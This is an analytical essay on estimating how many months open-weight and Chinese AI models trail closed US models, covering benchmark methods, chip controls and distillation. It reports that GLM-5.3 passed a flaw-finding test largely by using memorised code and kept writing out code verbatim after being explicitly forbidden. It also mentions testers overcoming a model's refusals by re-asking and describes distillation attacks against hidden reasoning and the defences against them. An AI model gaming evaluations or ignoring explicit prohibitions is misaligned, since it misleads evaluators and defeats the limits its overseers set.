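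OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. By October, six months later, no open model had matched it, so the lag was already longer than the 3.5-month average Epoch AI had calculated. Epoch AI warned that it had not yet scored some newer open models that were probably better than R1, so open developers may have been closer to o3 than its data showed. But it later scored DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, slightly below o3. Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026, more than nine months after o3's release.

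Leaving out unmatched levels tends to make the average lag too short, because it excludes slow matches that are still in progress. On WeirdML, for example, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models had still not caught up with the o1 generation eleven months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. An average of completed matches would omit this lag. Recording it as eleven months would also be wrong, since the true lag was longer.

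Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they solve it with survival analysis. The usual method, called Kaplan–Meier, uses each unfinished case for as long as it has lasted and then drops it. At every time when a match occurs, the forecaster takes n, the number of levels still unmatched and under observation just before, and d, the number matched at that time. The share still unmatched after t months is the product of these fractions up to t:

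S(t) = Π (1 − d/n)

Suppose a leader has reached six levels. A rival matched three of them after 3, 5 and 8 months. The other three have been unmatched for 2, 6 and 10 months so far.

| Months since the leader reached the level | Levels still under observation (n) | Matched (d) | Share still unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |

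The three completed lags average 5.3 months, but the median in the table is eight months, when the share still unmatched first falls below half. The table also implies a 30 per cent chance that a match takes longer than eight months, which the average of completed lags does not show.

The method assumes that levels not yet matched are otherwise like those already matched. This assumption would fail if, for example, the newest levels were harder to match. The method also treats each level as independent evidence, although one strong release can match several levels on the same day. If a rival matched six levels with two models, those six levels provide little more information than two would.

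Here are some of the levels in Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, with the lags worked out from the scores alone and no allowance for uncertainty:

| Closed model | ECI | Release | First open-weight model above it | Months to 28 May 2026 or to the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 8.4 |
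| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 18 November 2025 | none | more than 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 19 February 2026 | none | more than 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 23 April 2026 | none | more than 1.1 |

The three unmatched levels had so far gone unmatched for less time than either of the two completed lags, so they give no reason to expect longer or shorter lags in future. Treating all five as complete would give an average of 5.7 months, which is shorter than both completed lags.

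The table also shows why matching a particular model can take much longer than the lag reported in headlines. K2.6 came out 8.4 months after GPT-5 but scored 1.6 points higher. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that higher score in November, so K2.6 was only about five months behind when measured at its own level. Two weeks before K2.6 came out, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had missed GPT-5's score by 0.06 points. GLM-5.1 was the best open model at the time, 1.7 points above Kimi K2.5, but it did not shorten the standing lag because GPT-5 was still the first closed model to score above both.

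A forecaster who added Epoch AI's October 2025 average lag of three months to GPT-5's release date would have expected an open model to match GPT-5 in November 2025. Judged on scores alone, no open model did so until April 2026. The 5 per cent rule could give an earlier date. Anyone asking when others will have a model as good as GPT-5 needs the time from GPT-5's release to the first match, and has to decide how close a model must come to count as a match.

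### The published estimates

The main estimates of the open-weight lag use different scales and different definitions:

| Estimate | Scale | Lag of open-weight models | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | separate benchmarks | about a year | 16 months for Llama 3.1 405B to match GPT-4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI | 3 months (3.5 before rounding) | 90% range 1.1 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI | 4 months | 6 months without the 5% rule |
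| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index 4.1 | 3.4 months at release | 2.2 to 9.8 months for different models |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | METR time horizons | 4.4 months | no range in Tom's Hardware's account |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index 1 | 64 days at release, 93 days standing | 71 to 175 days for other models |

The estimates in the table are not comparable enough to show a trend. The fall from a year to three months coincides with a change from separate benchmarks to the ECI. Epoch AI describes its May 2026 lag of four months as slightly larger than its October lag, but four months is well within the earlier range of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates from averaging over levels to averaging over days.

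The average also combines periods with very different lags. By Epoch AI's count, DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, scoring 125 to GPT-4's 126. A few months later, the lag was zero for seven weeks, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. A forecaster who knows only the average would underestimate the chance of both a very quick match and one that takes over a year.

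Mozilla estimated its 4.4-month lag by fitting trends to METR's time horizons, with data up to 1 September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla estimates that closed models can handle tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours and that open models reach the same length about four months later. It also found that the time horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates are right, the lag shrinks as tasks get longer. Each doubling takes open models 1.6 months less, so a lag of 4.4 months on ten-hour tasks implies a lag of 6.0 months on five-hour tasks. If the same trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones, but extrapolating that far is a much riskier use of the data.

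Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months is more precise than METR's data can support. At one doubling every 5.5 months, the range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 spans about 20 months of progress. Fitting a line through many models averages out part of the error, but probably not enough to distinguish 4.4 months from three or six. Mozilla's figure is close to Epoch AI's, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks because Mozilla fitted a line to task lengths, while Epoch AI used an average with a 5 per cent rule. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, has described the report as partly advocacy.

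Mozilla measured models through online services, where the provider supplies the hardware. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best one that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. The lag is therefore longer than 4.4 months for someone who has to run the model privately.

Different measures of the lag can disagree widely even for the same few months, as they did in the winter of 2024–25. In an earlier edition of its report, described in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla put the average gap at 8.04 percentage points in January 2024, 0.5 that August, and close to zero by February 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. But yaroslavvb's largest lag, 9.8 months, is for DeepSeek V3, from December 2024. R1 was a much stronger model than V3, which explains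 some of the difference. The choice of tests probably explains much of the rest, since a gap in percentage points can vanish when open and closed models both do well on older benchmarks. By July 2026, the gap Mozilla reported had grown again to 3.3 points.

The average lag across benchmarks can stay flat while the lags on individual benchmarks move in opposite directions. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a post on Doubleword's company blog, calculates the open-weight lag separately for 18 Artificial Analysis measures. The average stayed just under five months throughout, but the lag on the coding index fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other measures rose moderately. A forecast about automated programming should therefore not use the same lag as one about scientific knowledge.

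Epoch AI's scores also give a lag between China and the United States. The best Chinese model in the May 2026 table was Kimi K2.6, which also led the open-weight group, and the models ahead of it were American. On 28 May, the Chinese lag was therefore also at least 6.3 months by scores alone. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is longer, at about eight months, but it concerns a different model and a different set of tests. The Chinese and open-weight lags will differ once a closed Chinese model outscores the best open-weight model. This nearly happened in April 2026, when Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max Preview came out on the same day as K2.6 and scored only 1.4 points lower.

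Two limitations that Epoch AI lists suggest the true lag is longer than its estimate. The ECI includes only models with enough public test results, so it misses models that leading laboratories have built but not released. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

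## Checking the lag against private and specialised tests

If open-weight models trail by five months on public tests and nine on private ones, a forecaster who uses public scores may start from a lag that is four months too short. But private tests also have faults, and some make rivals look further behind than they are. To choose between the two numbers, the forecaster needs to know what raises or lowers each one.

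A faulty score distorts the lag only if the fault affects the rival and the leader unequally. How many months it adds or hides depends on how quickly the leaders were improving when they passed the rival's level:

error in the lag (months) ≈ error in the rival's score ÷ points the leaders gained per month

A score that is five points too high makes a rival look one month closer than it is if the leaders were gaining five points a month, and five months closer if they were gaining one. Inflated scores therefore distort the lag most on old benchmarks, where the leaders have almost stopped improving.

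### What makes a rival look too strong

The questions in a public benchmark, and often the answers, are available to anyone, so both can end up in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce a memorised answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen without any intent to cheat.

The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can look for the places where the altered one differs, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. The 80 per cent figure somewhat overstates the problem,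 because in some runs the remembered code only supported what the model had already found. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this use of memory, because the remembered code is in the model's weights. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly wrote out remembered code word for word when Irregular had explicitly forbidden it.

Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code. Its finding is good evidence that such a test overstates GLM-5.3's skill at discovering new flaws, but weaker evidence that the test understates GLM-5.3's lag. The test would understate the lag only if GLM-5.3 relied on memory more than its closed competitors do.

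Developers can also tune a model to a well-known benchmark without training on its questions. They train it on similar tasks, run the benchmark after each change and keep whatever raises the score. The model may improve at that type of task but very little at anything else.

A developer that publishes its own results also chooses which benchmarks to report, how long the model may work on each question, which tools it may use and how many solved examples it is given first. Readers of a launch announcement see only the combination the developer decided to publish.

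### What makes a rival look too weak

Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run a Chinese developer's open-weight model through another hosting company that promises not to store the questions, instead of using the developer's own service. Bugs at the hosting company can make the model perform slightly worse than its developer intended, and small losses are hard to notice. This problem mainly affects private tests, so it could explain part of the longer lag on them.

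Testers also have to draw out what a model can do, which they call elicitation. The instructions, the tools and the software that lets the model work through many steps all affect the score, and a setup that suits one company's models may suit another's less well. UK AISI did not optimise its setup for open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Refusals can also look like inability. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes declined tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. UK AISI got past these refusals by asking again.

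The largest effect may come from the budget of tokens, the word-sized pieces in which models read and write text. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's time-horizon method to 291 tasks in offensive cybersecurity. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus found that the horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget is worth this much progress:

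5.7 × log₂(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 10 months

Lyptus put open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones, which is little more than half of that. A tester who gave the leader ten million tokens and the rival two million could therefore measure a lag that came mostly from the difference in budgets.

Even tests with equal token limits can mislead, because token prices vary widely between models. At the developers' advertised prices, a UK AISI test run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but only $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times, and one of those runs might succeed even if most fail. A forecast about what people can do with a fixed sum of money therefore needs a test that limits spending in dollars.

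### Seventeen benchmarks, public and private

The comparison found lags of four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. On most of them, the analysts set a threshold at every five percentage points. For each threshold, they measured the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so. This produced about 110 lags, and the current estimates come from smoothed curves through them.

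Few benchmarks have results for every important model. If a missing model would probably have changed a lag significantly, the analysts left that lag out. They had Claude Opus 4.7 make most of these judgements and overruled it in some cases, always to keep a lag it had rejected. The selection is therefore partly subjective, although they published the reasons for each decision.

In both groups of benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The two groups have no benchmark in common, so a fluke in one test cannot explain the trend in both. The current lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones.

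Secrecy may not fully explain the longer lag on private benchmarks, because they also cover different work. They include FrontierMath's research-level problems, the ARC-AGI puzzles and METR's long software tasks, while the public group includes old collections of school mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The three reasoning benchmarks, all private, show the longest lag of any subject. Open-weight models might do badly on them because their developers could not see the questions or because the models are weaker at reasoning, and these data are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

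Several other problems would make the private lag look too long. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and closed models' services had some exposure to the ARC-AGI questions. If either raised closed models' scores, the lag was measured from too early a date. The first model to cross a threshold also tends to have had a lucky run, and closed models have more chances of one because benchmarks usually test more of them than open models. The hosting faults would also make the lag look longer. The older public data are weak for a different reason. About 70 per cent of the scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics set, come from developers' own reports, with varying numbers of solved examples in the prompt.

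The analysts suspect that the lag is even longer on everyday work than on private benchmarks. They reason that big closed developers have more varied data and more business customers whose use shows them what to fix, whereas all developers train on the easily graded tasks that are also convenient as benchmarks. They call this speculation, and their data do not test it. Given errors in both directions, a forecaster should not simply double every public lag. For general capability, a range of five to nine months is a more defensible starting point than either figure alone.

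### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. In its technical report, DeepSeek put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

CAISI's method is a simpler relative of the one behind the ECI. It works with single tasks instead of whole benchmarks and treats all tasks as equally steep. For a model of capability θ and a task of difficulty δ:

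chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then converts capability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. To estimate the lag, CAISI scored 35 models on 16 benchmarks and drew one trend line through the leading US models and another through the leading Chinese models.

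CAISI published V4 Pro's results on nine benchmarks in five domains:

| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond: difficult hacking exercises | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified: repairing real programs | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench: rewriting tools in another programming language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
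| Science | FrontierScience: olympiad and doctoral-level problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond: multiple-choice questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2: puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

On SWE-Bench Verified and the five science and mathematics tests, V4 Pro averages 88 per cent and Opus 4.6 averages 87. Those six results alone would support DeepSeek's claim that the two models are level. On the other three tests, V4 Pro is 14 to 17 points behind, so the dispute is mostly about which tests should count.

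PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set that CAISI used are not public, so contamination or tuning could explain why V4 Pro does relatively better on other tests. The mathematics contests may also be too easy to show a difference, since all three models scored at least 92 per cent. Or V4 Pro may really be weaker at long tasks with tools and at unfamiliar puzzles. In each case, the harder tests are the better guide for a forecast about hacking or programming.

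The estimated lag also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gives each domain equal weight and divides that weight equally among the domain's benchmarks, so on these nine benchmarks ARC-AGI-2 alone would count as much as the three mathematics contests together. This is a reasonable way to stop one subject from dominating, but someone who cares mainly about mathematics would calculate a much shorter lag from the same results.

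CAISI took several precautions against making V4 Pro look too weak. It ran the model on rented processors with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked the installation by reproducing DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond result. It gave all models the same software for using tools and the same token limits. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 Pro did well. The token limits were fairly low, however, at one million for PortBench and the hacking exercises and half a million for SWE-Bench Verified, with tokens weighted by type. CAISI also estimated the 32 per cent on the hacking exercises from only some of the tasks.

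Random error matters less than the choice of tests, which could shift the lag by several months. The 95 per cent range for V4 Pro's score is 28 points either way. If V4 Pro is level with GPT-5, US models gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or 54 a month. At that rate, 28 points amount to about half a month.

The Decoder objected that the Artificial Analysis index shows a steady gap. This challenges the widening gap in CAISI's chart, not the eight-month estimate. The gap in points can widen without the lag growing. If the frontier speeds up from 12 to 24 points a year, a rival that stays eight months behind goes from eight points behind to 16. In its text, CAISI claims only that the US frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, not that the lag has grown.

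CAISI's later results also give reason to doubt that the lag is growing. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, was similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a forecaster who extrapolated a growing lag from V4 Pro would have been wrong about the next leading Chinese release.

### Cyber capabilities: four to seven months

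UK AISI's July study compared the same two Chinese models with closed ones on cybersecurity alone. Its main test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Each model had five attempts per task, each of up to 2.5 million tokens. The second test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Models made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, and UK AISI averaged the number of steps they completed.

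| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| 70 narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Simulated network | DeepSeek V4 Pro | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

UK AISI summarises its findings as a lag of 4 to 7 months, but that range describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. On the network, DeepSeek's V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was itself behind the cyber frontier. The range therefore fits forecasts of when any open-weight model will match a closed one, but it is too short for forecasts about DeepSeek.

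In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. For comparability with older results, it used only 70 of its current 96 tasks. When it repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, each open model still matched the same closed ones, so the four- and five-month lags are unlikely to result from small token budgets. But UK AISI did not publish the 2025 results in detail. GLM-5.2's lag on the network would also fit within the earlier range, so the evidence for a shrinking lag comes mainly from the narrow tasks.

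UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, but the evidence is weakest for the hardest tasks. Only eight of the 70 tasks are at expert level, so each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points of that level's score.

UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has far fewer simulated networks than tasks, although its other networks gave broadly similar results. The cause of a failure is also harder to identify. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. The difference matters for forecasting because a developer might fix one of these weaknesses much faster than the other. The simulation also has no people or software defending the network, so reaching a given step does not show that a model could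 do the same against a well-protected company.

CAISI's tests also support the shorter lag. They put GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities at about the level of Opus 4.6, which is four months older, though CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. The two institutes work together, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected testers. According to The Decoder, they jointly found that a later Chinese model, Kimi K3, was ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the US leaders.

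All these lags are for levels that closed models had reached by February 2026. UK AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A forecaster who expects open-weight models to match that jump four months after April assumes that a large jump takes no longer to copy than a small one.

In October 2026 Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, level in cybersecurity with closed models from six to seven months earlier. It used a separate index, the Cyber ECI, because the general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the researchers added 34 cyber benchmarks, refitted the index, and re-estimated each model's capability from its cyber scores alone. Public discussion of an earlier version should be kept separate from these results, because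 Epoch AI built that version from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measured how well models write exploits.

Epoch AI scales the Cyber ECI to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the Cyber ECI cannot show whether cyber skills have improved faster than other skills. The scaling does not affect the lag, because stretching the scale does not change how the models rank.

There is so far no firm basis for adjusting a general lag by a standard amount for cybersecurity. In Epoch AI's figures, open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity and four months behind in general, but the four-month figure counts near misses as matches. Without that rule, the general lag was six months, which leaves hardly any difference. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a shorter lag in cybersecurity than overall.

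### A test that few developers have practised for

A new and unusual benchmark offers a different check on contamination and tuning, since developers have had little time or reason to prepare for it. One example is Epoch AI's furniture-assembly benchmark of September 2026, which tests visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photographs from three furniture builds. Epoch AI says the idea came from a staff gathering where the team laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI systems the manual, and asked in which step each part first appears.

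The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. If each photograph counts as one question, chance alone gives a score of 80 per cent a standard error of about five points. Closed models gained about five points a month, so this error equals about one month of lag. The seven-month lag is longer than the usual public estimates and within the five to nine months that the 17 benchmarks suggest. Open-weight developers may have put less work into images than into text, though, so the result does not prove that tuning shortens the public lag.

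### Choosing the test

A forecaster should choose the test whose tasks most resemble the capability in the forecast, even if a broader index has more data. For intrusions into company networks, UK AISI's simulated network is closer to the real task than its narrow tasks are, so the forecast should start from a lag of seven months or more, with a wide margin because the evidence is weaker. For replacing a closed model in routine programming, PortBench is more informative than a mathematics contest on which every model scores above 90 per cent.

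Where several tests come equally close, these questions help to choose between them:

- Could either developer have trained on the questions or tuned its model to them?
- Did the same tester run both models, with a working copy of the rival and the budget that a real user would have?
- Do both models score well away from zero and full marks?

A test that fails one of these checks can still be useful if the forecaster knows whether the fault makes the measured lag too long or too short. If only a developer's own public scores exist, the true lag is probably longer than they suggest. If an outside tester used a poor host or a small budget for the rival alone, the true lag is probably shorter than the measured one. When two good tests disagree, the forecaster can keep both lags as a range instead of averaging them. UK AISI's narrow tasks and Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, for example, give a range of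 four to seven months.

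## What shortens and lengthens the lag

A past lag is a good guide to the next one only if the conditions that produced it continue. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. In autumn 2026 the US government tried to lengthen the lag by restricting access to chips, and the leading US companies tried to lengthen it by making their models harder to copy. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much the short lag depended on copying and access to chips, and how much it depended on causes that are hard to change.

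### Chips

A developer with more computing power can train larger models and test more ideas. Computing power matters most in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Post-training, which refines how the model does particular tasks, depends more on good examples. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, drew on this difference in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expected limits on rented computing to hinder the pretraining of flagship models, and measures against distillation to have an earlier effect, on the smaller releases between flagships.

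According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the leading US laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese ones rent abroad. Based on the past relationship between computing power and capability, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimates that this advantage alone should put China about 13 months behind.

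China would have even less computing power without American chips. The United States has required licences to ship Nvidia's H100 chips to China since 2022, but 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes three ways around the controls. Chinese companies bought more than a million graphics cards that fell just under the legal limits. Smugglers moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of better chips. Most important, companies rented chips in other countries, which US rules did not forbid. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented servers there and bring it home.

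These routes help to explain why earlier restrictions had less effect than intended. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu (Z.ai) on a list of companies that US suppliers may not sell to without a licence. Zhipu said this would not substantially affect its business, according to Bloomberg's *US Blacklists Tencent-Backed AI Startup as Tech Curbs Deepen* (2025). Eighteen months later its GLM-5.2 was among the best open-weight models.

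A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is aimed at renting. Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to provide Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold of roughly 750 H100s. Those that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one, and the US Commerce Department will decide case by case. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, describes the first effects:

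- Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters, in November. The rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later.
- Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not arrive until about the middle of 2027.

The sources could be exaggerating, since both companies would benefit if Washington believed the rule hurt too much or had already done enough. But some outside evidence suggests that Chinese customers have pulled back. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of spare computing capacity in Asian data centres, and The Information reported that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia.

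Longer intervals between releases lengthen the standing lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last, because the lag keeps growing until the next release:

average standing lag = release lag + half the interval between releases

Lengthening the time between major releases from six months to 12 would add three months to Moonshot's average lag and six months to its lag just before a new release. The effect on China as a whole should be smaller, because Moonshot and other companies release models in between. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out three months after Kimi K3, and Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November while GLM-5.5 was late. However, a model trained with less compute may also be weaker when it arrives, which the formula leaves out.

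The estimate that Chinese models may fall "up to nine months" behind comes from the Tom's Hardware article itself. The article starts from Mozilla's September estimate, which it gives as three to six months, and says the lag would grow to "an estimated nine months" if measures against distillation slowed Chinese developers further. It does not name an analyst or show a calculation. Nine months is plausible, and it happens to equal the top of Mozilla's range plus the three months from longer release intervals. But it is a journalist's judgement about what might happen, so forecasters should give it less weight than a measured lag.

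The rule will not affect all Chinese developers equally. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, performs two quadrillion low-precision operations per second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin when running a trained model. Huawei also depends on foreign parts, and 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 had Chinese-made memory.

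Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. The clearest sign would be a flagship model trained entirely on Chinese chips. If that model lagged no further behind than its predecessors, chip controls would have lost much of their effect. Until then, the number of licences that the Commerce Department grants in February and the release date of Kimi K4 are better evidence than predictions from either government.

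### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions and tasks, records the responses, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It is normal for a company to distil its own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a rival's model without permission is disputed. Rivals who do this most want the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, because it shows how the model breaks a problem down and corrects its mistakes, which the answer alone does not show.

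Distillation, or training on a leader's outputs, does not give a rival the leader's weights, and the rival still needs a capable pretrained model that can learn from those outputs. In April 2026 Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that distillation "can only improve models to a limited extent" and does not fully explain the progress of Chinese laboratories, which have published their own innovations.

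Hiding a model's reasoning protects some skills from copying better than others. In a mathematics problem whose answer is one number, nearly everything worth copying is in the reasoning. But when a model works on a program, the customer can see which files it edits and which commands it runs. ChinaTalk points out that a rival can train on these visible actions, check the code by running tests, and then improve its model through trial and error. Finding and exploiting software flaws is similar work. Hiding reasoning may therefore lengthen the lag less in programming and hacking than in mathematics.

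#### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*, it told the US Senate that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges since April. By September the alleged total was nearly 200 million exchanges, of which Anthropic attributed 151 million to Alibaba. It accused seven Chinese laboratories in all, according to ThePrint.

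The totals may have risen partly because Anthropic got better at detecting copying, so they do not measure how fast copying grew. They also do not measure how much each company gained. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in the February accusation, but DeepSeek and Moonshot had stronger models that spring.

Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have argued that distillation lets rivals reproduce advanced capabilities sooner and more cheaply. OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot.

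Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from changes to the model's architecture. That explanation is compatible with some distillation, because a company can improve a model's architecture before pretraining and then train it on a rival's outputs during post-training. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had been distilling, and had recently turned to models from Google and Meta. Z.ai did not respond when Reuters asked about the distillation accusations in October and again in November.

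All three accusers compete with the companies they accuse, so independent evidence is valuable. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using the outputs of American models for training in increasingly sophisticated ways. This makes it hard to argue that US companies made the practice up, but it doesn't show how much the practice contributed to any particular model.

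#### How many months it is worth

IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months China would otherwise lose to its shortage of computing power. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag Epoch AI observes.

The good fit should not inspire too much confidence, because IFP had little evidence for its estimate and relied partly on experiments that DeepSeek published with R1. Also, if distillation accounts for the whole difference between 13 months and the observed lag, nothing is left for other advantages of being second, such as reading the leader's papers or buying training material after its price has fallen. ChinaTalk believes that these advantages matter and that following the leader saves somewhat more than 6.5 months in total. If so, either the lag from computing alone is more than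 13 months or distillation saves less time than IFP thinks.

ChinaTalk concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States at all. This estimate applies to a complete loss of distillation and every similar advantage, which the defences of 2026 are far from achieving.

#### What the defences have done

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes them. New accounts can no longer alter certain parts of an earlier conversation with the latest models, and older models with weaker protections can't read the reasoning of newer ones. Two classifiers, programs trained to recognise extraction attempts, block suspicious requests. Anthropic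 also looks for accounts that share payment methods or send similar questions at a similar pace, and sometimes bans them within two hours.

OpenAI says testers who tried to recover its models' hidden reasoning used to succeed 54 per cent of the time and now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time.

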